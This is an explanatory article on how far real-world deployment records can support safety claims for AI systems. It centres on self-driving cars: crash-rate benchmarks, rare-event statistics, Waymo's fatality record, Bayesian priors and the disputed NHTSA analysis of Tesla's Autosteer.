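# What deployment data can and cannot prove about an AI system's safety

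## What a safety claim based on use consists of

Deployment data are records of how a system behaved in real use. For a self-driving car, they include crash reports, insurance claims, complaints, sensor logs and miles driven. For a language model, they include conversation logs and users' reports of harm. Companies use these records to argue that a system is safe, and critics and regulators often use the same records to argue that it is dangerous. Automated driving has the longest and most disputed record, and much of what researchers know about arguing from deployment data, including how such arguments go wrong, comes from it.

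A typical claim is "this system crashes 40 percent less than people do", which is close to a figure the US road-safety regulator once published for Tesla's Autosteer. Nobody can check this claim without knowing what counts as a crash, how much driving the count covers, which people the system is compared with, and where and when the driving took place. A complete claim therefore specifies an event, an exposure, a benchmark and a set of conditions.

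Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) also think it is too broad to ask whether an automated driving system is safer than human drivers. In *RAVE checklist*, a set of fifteen recommendations for studies of automated driving, these researchers from industry, insurance and universities suggest asking instead whether the system has a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same geographic area.

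### The four parts

The first part of the claim is the event being counted, which needs a definition because "crash" can mean anything from a scratched bumper to a death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives an example in which a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, which counted as a crash under the US federal reporting rules in force until 2025. A person who did the same would drive on without reporting it. Human drivers generally have to call the police only when someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, often about $1,000, and around half of their crashes are never reported to the police. Researchers therefore often count only police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that a human driver would ordinarily report them.

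Even an event that looks objective can bias the comparison. Tows are easy to count, but as Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues point out, a driverless car may need a tow after a minor collision that broke a sensor, where a person would have driven home. The choice of event also limits what the claim covers. Forty percent fewer crashes of all kinds does not mean 40 percent fewer deaths, since minor and fatal crashes have partly different causes.

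Exposure is the amount of use in which a harmful event could have happened. For cars it is usually miles driven, and the event rate is the number of events per mile or, more readably, per million miles. Suppose one fleet had 10 crashes last year over 1 million miles, and another had 30 over 6 million. The second fleet had three times as many crashes but was safer, because its rate was 5 crashes per million miles and the first fleet's was 10. If a third company reports 4 crashes but not its mileage, readers can't tell how its fleet compares. Its rate would be the highest of the three, at 40 per million miles, if the fleet drove 100,000 miles, and the lowest, at 0.4, if it drove 10 million. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a system that does more work has more chances to fail where someone can see it, so a count mixes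 the system's behaviour with the size of its deployment.

Companies sometimes publish miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. The two figures contain the same information, but differences in miles per crash are easy to misread. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50 percent fewer. For this reason, Scanlon and colleagues recommend events per mile in their checklist.

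The benchmark is the event rate the system is compared with, usually that of human drivers. If the system has 3 crashes per million miles and people have 5, the rate ratio is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6, which is what "40 percent less" means. Both rates have to count the same thing. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. Figures for automated fleets count crashed vehicles, while many published national statistics count crashes, and the national rate by vehicles is about 1.8 times the rate by crashes. If a fleet has 5.4 crashed vehicles per million miles and the official human figure is 5 crashes, the fleet's rate seems 8 percent higher. But the human rate is 9 when counted by vehicles, so the fleet's rate is actually 40 percent lower.

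A safety claim that compares a system with human drivers also has to specify which drivers. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. The researcher Noah Goodall has estimated crash rates for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Either comparison can be reasonable, but a system may crash less often than the average driver and still crash more often than the model driver.

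Any benchmark depends on a base rate, which is how often the event happens in the relevant population before anything is known about the system in question. Most people who take a herbal remedy for a cold recover within a couple of weeks, but so do most people who take nothing, so anyone who ignores the base rate will wrongly credit the remedy. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, gives the base rate of death on US roads in 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 10 million miles of ordinary driving would produce 0.12 deaths on average, so it is not yet unusual for a new fleet to have driven 10 million miles without a death. Base rates also change over time. The US figure for 1976 was 3.35, so a benchmark from the wrong year can make a system look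 better or worse than it is.

The last part of the claim is the set of conditions it covers. Every automated system except the most ambitious has an operating domain, which is the places, roads, weather and other conditions in which its maker means it to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, calls this the "operational design domain" and gives as one example a vehicle for use only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A spotless record there would not support any claim about driving on a motorway at night. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of the claim rather than a qualification to it, which seems right.

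With all four parts included, the opening sentence becomes a claim that someone could show to be false. It would read something like "On the surface streets of one named city in 2025, cars running this software with nobody at the wheel had 3 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 5 for human-driven cars on those streets."

### Chance and bias

A safety claim can have all its parts and still be wrong. One possible cause is confounding, which occurs when the groups being compared differ in something besides the system that also affects the event rate. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they are older. Comparisons of crash rates can be confounded in the same way by road type, time of day, weather and the age of the car.

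An estimate can also be wrong by chance. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. Suppose a gardener sows 100 seeds from a large sack and 80 come up. The usual 95 percent interval for the share of good seeds in the sack runs from about 72 to 88 percent. With 10,000 seeds and the same share of sprouts, it would run from about 79 to 81 percent. The "95 percent" means that if the sampling were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. People very often misread it as the probability that the true value lies inside one particular interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the 95 percent figure holds only if every assumption about how the data arose is correct. If the gardener took all the seeds from the dry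 top of a sack that was rotting at the bottom, the interval would be unreliable, and its width would not show the problem.

The gardener's mistake is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the cases in the data differ from those left out. Opinion surveys have the same bias when the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compares surveys of how many American adults had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine with the official count. One survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 answers a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited with more care, was off by about 4 points, and its much wider intervals contained the official figure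 in 10 of 11 rounds. The paper calculates that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 answers were only as informative as fewer than ten from a true random sample.

More data narrows the interval around an estimate but does not remove bias. A large biased record is in one respect worse than a small one, because it looks more precise. Crash comparisons have this problem when a company's sensors record every bump involving its self-driving cars, while the figures for human drivers include only reported crashes. Another hundred million miles of data would not correct that mismatch.

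### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that a system's record shows it is safe may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A limit claim is a claim that the event rate is below a stated number, such as 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles. It requires the event, the exposure, the conditions, and an interval for the rate whose upper end is below the limit. It doesn't require a comparison with human drivers, but someone has to defend the choice of 4.

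A comparison claim is a claim that the system's rate is lower than a human rate. It requires a human benchmark, and it is hard to count the same events in the same way for both.

A causal claim about a self-driving system is that there would have been more crashes if people had driven the same trips in the same cars. Nobody can observe those other trips. An experimenter would randomly assign each trip to the software or a human driver, so that other conditions were equal on average. Deployment data lack this random assignment because the company chooses the city, streets, hours and car, and any of these may account for a low crash rate.

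Suppose the system has 3 crashes per million miles, the limit is 4, and the city's drivers average 5. The limit claim and the comparison claim are both true. But if the system works only in quiet districts by day, and people driving similar cars there at those hours also have 3, then the system prevented no crashes and the causal claim is false. The causal claim can also be true when the limit claim is false. A system with 6 crashes per million miles on streets where people would have had 10 has prevented 4 crashes per million miles, but it is still over the limit.

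Someone deciding whether to permit a service may need only the limit claim. Someone who says the technology saves lives is making the causal claim. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to settle on the claim first and then ask what data it requires. Evaluators usually start from whatever data exist, and they tend to end up drawing a causal conclusion from a comparison.

### Who was driving

A safety claim based on use must first establish whether the driving record belongs to the human or the system. SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to who does which part of the driving. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls the speed. At Level 2, which the following chapters call "driver assistance", it does both, while the human watches the road, corrects the system and remains the driver throughout. At Level 3, still very rare, the system does all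 the driving but may ask a human to take over. Level 4 is driverless operation, in which the system drives and, if something fails, brings the car to safety without a human driver, but only within its operating domain. Level 5, which does not yet exist, would not have that limit. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as the system driving while "you ride".

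The automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. One trip can include miles driven by hand, miles driven with assistance and, in principle, miles driven at Level 4, so a record that adds them together doesn't describe any one of these kinds of driving.

Driver assistance records show how a human and a machine perform together. Suppose that over a million miles the software makes 100 errors that would each cause a crash, and drivers catch 98 of them. The record contains 2 crashes. Software that made only 4 such errors, with inattentive drivers who caught half, would also leave 2 crashes. Without drivers, the first system would have 100 crashes and the second 4, but the crash count doesn't reveal this difference. The quality of supervision also varies because, as IIHS notes, supervising a machine is monotonous, attention fades and many drivers trust the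 technology too much. A driver with assistance may therefore do better or worse than one without it. Scanlon and colleagues conclude in their checklist that records with a person behind the wheel cannot support claims about how a system performs without one.

NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times, so the safety record of a consumer car reflects both the driver and the system. The record of a driverless fleet comes much closer to reflecting the system alone. Remote staff may still advise a car when it is stuck, for example by telling it that the object in its lane is an empty bag, but the system does the driving.

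### Why driving is the test case

Self-driving cars suit a safety claim based on use better than most AI systems do. A crash leaves visible damage, sometimes injuries, and often a police report or an insurance claim, so people with no access to the software can count crashes.

Exposure can also be measured. Insurers want a unit of exposure that rises in proportion to the expected loss and is objective, cheap to obtain and easy to verify. Miles meet these criteria fairly well, though a mile downtown carries more risk than a mile in a suburb. Automated cars also record where and when they drove each mile, in far more detail than anyone has for human drivers. Human drivers provide the benchmark, with about 3.3 trillion miles driven a year in the United States alone and decades of public crash data.

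Outsiders often lack the data to check such a claim. Since 2021, a federal order called the Standing General Order has required automated-driving companies to report crashes, but not miles driven. Waymo, whose cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024, publishes its mileage voluntarily. According to IIHS, the other companies do not, so nobody outside them can work out how often their cars crash per mile.

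## How much operation is needed: the statistics of rare events

Anyone can calculate a company's crash rate once it publishes its mileage, but if the mileage is too low, the rate may reflect chance more than the system's safety. The problem is clearest with deaths because they are so rare.

The distance required depends on the claim. Showing that a death rate is below the human rate takes at least hundreds of millions of miles. Measuring the rate with any precision takes billions, and showing a small improvement on human drivers can take hundreds of billions.

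### A record without deaths

The simplest case is a fleet that has driven n miles without a death. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. If F is the same for every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the others, the chance of driving all n miles without a death is Rⁿ. In the same way, the chance of rolling a die ten times without a six is (5/6)¹⁰, about 16 percent.

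A dangerous fleet is unlikely to have a long clean run. To show with confidence C that a fleet's rate is below some limit, an evaluator therefore sets F at the limit and asks how long the run must be before a fleet at that limit would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C. That gives Rⁿ = 1 − C, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 percent confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), which is nearly −3. When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost −F. So n is about 3/F, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule gives F from n. A doctor who gives a new drug to 300 patients and sees no serious reaction can rule out a reaction rate above 3/300, or 1 in 100, but not a rate of 1 in 200.

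*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this formula to self-driving cars, using the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. At 99 percent confidence the distance rises to about 420 million miles, and at 50 percent, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, it falls to about 64 million. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the 50 percent test half the time.

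Driving 275 million miles without a death is also hard. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of doing it, and even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would have at least one death about one time in four. A fleet with one death can still show the same thing, but it needs about 435 million miles in total. With two deaths, it needs about 580 million.

All these numbers depend on events being independent, which is doubtful for cars that share software because, unlike human drivers, they could all fail at once. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an incident in April 2026 in which the Chinese driverless-taxi service Apollo Go seemed to shut down across Wuhan. Its cars stopped all over the city, some on freeways, and several crashes apparently followed. If deaths came in pairs, a fleet with the same death rate would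 have half as many fatal crashes, so it would need to drive twice as far without one, 550 million miles, to support the same claim. Nobody knows how strongly fatal errors cluster in a driverless fleet, so the mileages calculated by assuming independence are best read as minimums.

The formula also assumes a constant rate. If the rate changes over time or differs between cities, the bound still holds for the average over all the miles driven, but it may not hold for the software now on the road, which is updated frequently.

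### Measuring a rate and showing an improvement

A clean record can support a claim that the rate is below some limit, but it gives a poor estimate of the rate itself, because measuring a rate requires events to count. If a fleet has x deaths, chance alone typically moves that count up or down by about the square root of x, and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side. With 96 deaths, the square root is about 9.8, so the interval extends about 19 deaths, or 20 percent, either way. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent therefore takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Halving the error takes four times as many deaths, and so four times as many miles.

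Most developers want to show that their system is safer than human drivers. An evaluator may declare a system safer when it isn't, and a 95 percent confidence level limits the chance of that error to 5 percent. The data may also fail to show that a system is safer when it is. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real improvement, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent.

Kalra and Paddock suppose that a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers. A study covering about 5 billion miles would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99, a gap just large enough to distinguish from chance.

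Injuries and crashes are far more common, so they need fewer miles. The report's figures for the three tasks are these:

| What the record has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
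| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20 percent lower, with 80 percent power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before releasing a product. That was reasonable in 2016, when Google's fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in automated mode over six years. The required distance is unchanged, but today's larger fleets can cover it sooner. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 100 million driverless miles, roughly nine times the pace of the hypothetical 100-car fleet.

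The report also mentions a less demanding test, in which a regulator might accept a system that is at most slightly worse than human drivers while expecting it to be better. If the permitted margin is 10 percent and the system is truly 20 percent better, the same formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

### Why the size of the improvement matters so much

People often quote the 11 billion miles as if it were the distance any self-driving car must cover. It is the distance for a 20 percent improvement. If H is the human rate and A is the improvement as a fraction, the report's formula for 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power comes to

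n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

The 6.2 comes from the chosen confidence and power. The improvement is squared in the denominator, so small improvements take far more miles to detect than large ones. Detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles, or almost 10,000 years of driving for the 100 cars. Detecting a 50 percent improvement would take 1.1 billion miles.

At 90 percent the formula gives about 70 million miles, which cannot be right. Human drivers would cause an average of only 0.76 deaths over that distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have no deaths 47 percent of the time, so even a perfect record would prove very little. The figure also contradicts the rule of three, which requires 275 million miles without a death however good the system is.

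The mistake comes from an approximation. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, which is lopsided when the expected count is small because the count can't fall below zero. The report replaces it with the symmetrical normal curve, which is easier to work with and, by the report's own account, suitable when the expected number of events is above 30. In the formula for deaths, the fleet's expected count drops below 30 once the improvement passes about 31 percent, yet the report's charts continue well beyond that. Using the Poisson distribution itself gives much longer distances:

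| True reduction in deaths | Miles by the report's formula | Human deaths expected over those miles | Miles by exact Poisson calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.1 billion | 12 | 1.8 billion |
| 80 percent | 180 million | 1.9 | 580 million |
| 90 percent | 70 million | 0.76 | 435 million |

The exact figures are still for 95 percent confidence and at least 80 percent power. The report's main point still holds with these figures, and is stronger for large improvements. The figures also show that a fleet much safer than human drivers could demonstrate that it is safer in several hundred million miles, a distance a large commercial service could drive.

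Kalra and Paddock call even their own figures optimistic because they treat the human rate as known exactly. It isn't, partly because a single year's deaths only give an estimate of the underlying rate. This sampling uncertainty matters little in practice, since the human record is so much larger than any fleet's. Waymo tested this by comparing its 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles with human comparison groups of different sizes. Once the human group exceeded 100 million miles, adding more miles hardly changed the confidence interval.

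Their other reasons, unreported crashes and a human rate that changes over time, are more serious. A fleet may need years to prove that it beats the human rate, and the rate may change in that time. The benchmark also depends on which vehicles it includes. The US rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the number of miles needed.

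### Waymo's miles and the deaths in its record

Waymo's fleet had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. NHTSA (2026) estimates the US death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, which puts the threshold for a clean record at 272 million miles. Waymo was about a million miles short, a distance its fleet covers in a couple of days.

Such a near miss means little, because the threshold depends on the benchmark. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the threshold to about 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of the year, which would lower the threshold to about 267 million. None of these national figures is specific to the streets where Waymo operates.

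Two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars by the time the fleet reached 127 million miles, in September 2025. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* (2026). The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another car struck the motorcyclist and drove off.

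A third death occurred after the June mileage figure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a man in Dallas in August, and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

The Waymo does not appear to have started the sequence that led to the death in any of these accounts. The crashes should still be counted, because the human benchmark includes many drivers who were just as blameless, and removing blameless crashes from only one side would make the comparison unfair.

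There has been a public dispute over how to count fatal crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation that divides Waymo's 127 million miles by two deaths. The result, one per 63.5 million miles, looks worse than the human figure it cites, one per 80 million. The Argument replies that this is the same mismatch as comparing crashed vehicles with crashes. The Waymo figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and the human figure counts deaths. By The Argument's calculation, human-driven vehicles are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, which makes Waymo's record slightly better.

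Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. The Tempe crash involved three vehicles and the San Francisco crash seven, so Waymo's share was a third of one death plus a seventh of another, or about 0.47 deaths. This figure can be compared directly with the ordinary human death rate. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths over 271.3 million miles.

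The data are still very thin, though the difference sounds large. Suppose that the two known crashes are the only fatal ones through June 2026. By The Argument's figure, human-driven vehicles would have had about 4.8 fatal involvements over the same distance. A fleet with the same underlying rate would have two or fewer about 14 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck at the usual 5 percent standard. With two involvements, Waymo would need about 350 million miles in total to meet that standard. If the Dallas crash counts as a third, it would need about 430 million, and somewhat more still if the benchmark reflects the recent fall in US deaths.

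Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. Zipper cites Koopman's estimate that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. At the pace of early 2026, that would take more than eight years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

The Argument nonetheless considers the practical question settled, because Waymo has had far fewer crashes with injuries or airbag deployments than its human benchmarks. This inference from common events to a rare one is sensible as long as the system does not have some unusual way of killing people that seldom causes lesser injuries. How much weight it deserves depends on what else an evaluator knows about the system, which the formulas above leave out.

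### Adding what was known before

The RAND calculations leave out what engineers learn about a fleet before its first mile on the road, by examining its design and testing it on closed tracks and in simulation. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

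Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with miles on the road. An evaluator begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates based on the earlier evidence. The evaluator then updates the prior by shifting probability toward the rates that make the observed record more likely.

Software reliability researchers studied this approach long before driverless taxis existed, mainly because of aircraft. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this from operation alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

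In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways around the problem. One was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a failure of one would not matter. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, they would almost never fail together. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could not establish independence at the level required.

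Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied Bayesian reasoning to failure-free operation. If an evaluator starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t / (t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so a system that has run 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Strong prior evidence improves the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no available combination of evidence could justify confidence in a failure rate as low as one per billion hours.

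The target for cars is much easier. At 30 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one per 3 million hours, some 300 times higher than the aircraft target. Prior evidence might make a real difference for cars if people could agree on the prior.

A full prior requires a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues therefore applied conservative Bayesian inference to road testing in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). An evaluator only has to make a partial statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

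For a fleet without deaths, the least favourable prior puts 90 percent of the probability exactly at a tenth of the human rate, the worst value that the statement allows. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate, where a dangerous system would be hardest to detect.

If a fleet's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, which RAND puts at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance that it drives 76 million miles without a death is 92 percent. If its rate is just above the human rate, the chance is 44 percent. Multiplying each chance by its prior probability gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 for the safe possibility and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044 for the dangerous one. After 76 million miles without a death, the probability that the fleet is safe is therefore 0.828 / 0.872, or 95 percent. So the evaluator needs 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95 percent confident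 that the fleet is no more deadly than human drivers.

The obvious objection is that the prior does most of the work. Before the fleet drove at all, the evaluator already gave odds of 9 to 1 that it was safe. The 76 million miles only raised the odds to 19 to 1, slightly more than doubling them. An evaluator who started with a different level of confidence would need a very different distance:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Clean miles required for 95 percent confidence that it is no higher than the human rate |
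|---|---|
| 10 percent | 524 million |
| 50 percent | 300 million |
| 80 percent | 159 million |
| 90 percent | 76 million |
| 95 percent | none |

Someone who starts out 95 percent confident that the fleet is safe needs no driving at all. Someone who starts at 50 percent needs slightly more than the rule of three requires, even though the Bayesian method uses additional evidence, because the two methods measure different things. The rule of three limits how often a dangerous fleet would pass the test, while the Bayesian method gives the probability that this fleet is safe, calculated here under the worst prior consistent with the starting confidence.

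Even one failure can also greatly reduce confidence in the fleet. If one person died during the 76 million miles, the least favourable prior would put the 90 percent at the lowest rate allowed, because an almost perfect system would hardly ever produce a death and the death would then count heavily against it. Without a lower limit on the rate, confidence would fall to zero, so the evaluator must also state the lowest rate they find believable. If that limit were a hundredth of the human rate, one death would reduce confidence from 95 percent to about 17 percent.

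The method does make the prior visible. A company that releases a driverless car before it has hundreds of millions of miles of driving data is already relying on judgement, and critics can at least challenge a stated prior of 90 percent. But the people best placed to supply the number usually work for the company, and they have no formula for checking whether 90 percent was too high.

Evaluators can test part of that judgement using more common events. If simulations predict a fleet's rate of injury crashes, the first few million miles will start to show whether the prediction was right. An accurate prediction would give evaluators some reason to trust the same simulations about deaths, provided the simulations include the situations that kill people.

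## The US regulator's before-and-after study of Tesla Autosteer

Airbag crashes, unlike deaths, are common enough for researchers to measure a change in their rate within a couple of years. In 2017 the US regulator, NHTSA, reported that the airbag crash rate of Tesla cars fell by almost 40 percent once they had Autosteer, Tesla's automatic steering. The study covered 278 airbag crashes over about 300 million miles, and chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large with so many crashes. The study's weakness was that more than half the cars were missing part of their mileage data.

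### The crash and the finding

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when a truck turned left across the highway. The car hit the trailer and Brown died. Autopilot was a driver assistance package combining adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the file that closed the agency's investigation, concludes that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. Brown did not brake or steer. The car's automatic emergency braking did not react either, but it was designed for rear-end collisions, not crossing traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents, later attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's overreliance on the automation.

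NHTSA's investigation covered the 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from model years 2014 to 2016 that had the Autopilot package. The agency closed it on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect, but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed. In a short passage near the end of its report, the agency stated that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". It charted the rates before and after installation but omitted the numbers of crashes and miles used to calculate them. According to a footnote, the rates covered all driving in each period, whether or not Autopilot was on.

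Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted the sentence the same day. Fortune (2017) wrote that the data supported his claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives. IoT World Today (2017) wrote that every car came with the necessary hardware, but owners had to pay for the software and could add it after buying the car, which allowed "a perfect before-and-after comparison". If the same people drive the same cars in both periods, the effects of their age, caution and daily routes mostly cancel out.

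Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless-car regulation, was more doubtful. He said in Stanford CIS's *Tesla Keeps Using Disputed Crash Stat to Defend Autopilot* that if the figure was even close to true, Autosteer was one of the biggest safety advances since the seat belt.

### The lawsuit over the data

Randy Whitfield, who runs the Maryland data-analysis company Quality Control Systems, wanted to check the calculation. In February 2017 he asked NHTSA for the mileage and airbag data under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency promised an answer by mid-April but did not send one, so the company sued in June. Safety Research & Strategies' *Quality Control Systems Corp. Sues DOT for Tesla Data* (2017) records two objections he could make without the data, that the finding concerned the installation of Autosteer, not its use, and that NHTSA had published no crash counts,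 mileages or confidence intervals.

NHTSA formally refused the request in July, a month after the lawsuit began, arguing that releasing the data would harm Tesla's competitive position and expose the agency's internal deliberations. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that often works with Whitfield, describes what followed. In September 2018 Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to rule outright for either side, but she was unconvinced by the agency's arguments. She wrote that the investigator seemed to have done "a straightforward mathematical calculation", dividing airbag deployments by miles. NHTSA then withdrew the confidential status it had granted Tesla and released the data on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request.

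Later requests for Tesla records have been less successful. According to the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the same judge let NHTSA withhold other Tesla documents as confidential. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that in 2026 a federal judge also let the agency withhold software versions and crash narratives from The Washington Post, but was not yet persuaded that it could withhold data on the operating domain.

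### Rebuilding the 40 percent

The spreadsheet NHTSA released records 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The rates are 1.33 and 0.81 crashes per million miles, which gives a rate ratio of 0.61, or a fall of 39 percent.

The usual 95 percent interval for a ratio of two independent counts starts with the square root of 1/86 + 1/192, which is 0.13. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.254, and e raised to that power is 1.29. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 0.61 by 1.29 gives an interval from about 0.48 to 0.79. The whole interval is well below 1, so if the counts and miles are right, chance is a poor explanation for the fall.

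Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), the reanalysis that followed the lawsuit, traces the study's incorrect mileage figures to Tesla's response to a data request. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla had apparently supplied two odometer readings instead, the last one before installation and the next one after it.

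When the two readings are equal, they give the exact mileage at installation. But if a car's last reading before installation was 1,000 miles and its next was 6,000, Autosteer was installed at some unknown point in between. NHTSA counted the first 1,000 miles as "before" and everything beyond 6,000 as "after", and left out the 5,000 in between. If the earlier reading was missing, NHTSA counted no "before" miles for the car.

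Sorting the cars by the state of their mileage records shows how much this matters:

| Mileage record | Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before | Airbag crashes and miles after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million | up 59 percent |
| Readings before and after, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million | down 55 percent |
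| A reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million | none can be calculated |
| No reading before or after installation | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million | none can be calculated |
| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 in 0.1 million | 5 in −0.1 million | none can be calculated |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million | down 39 percent |

The spreadsheet shows negative mileage for eleven cars because they had no final odometer reading and NHTSA subtracted their earlier reading from zero. This error is too small to affect the result.

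The 18 crashes with no miles counted for them are a much bigger problem. Three of the 14,791 cars without mileage readings had an airbag crash before Autosteer was installed, so at least some of these cars had "before" miles. NHTSA seems to have assumed that they had none because they came from the factory with Autosteer. The 14,260 cars with only a later reading had the other 15 crashes, and the cars that crashed must have been driven some distance first.

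Counting a crash without the corresponding miles raises the "before" rate. Removing those 18 crashes leaves 68 in 64.8 million miles, or 1.05 per million, and the fall in the crash rate shrinks from 39 percent to about 22 percent. The interval for the ratio becomes 0.59 to 1.02, which includes 1, meaning no change.

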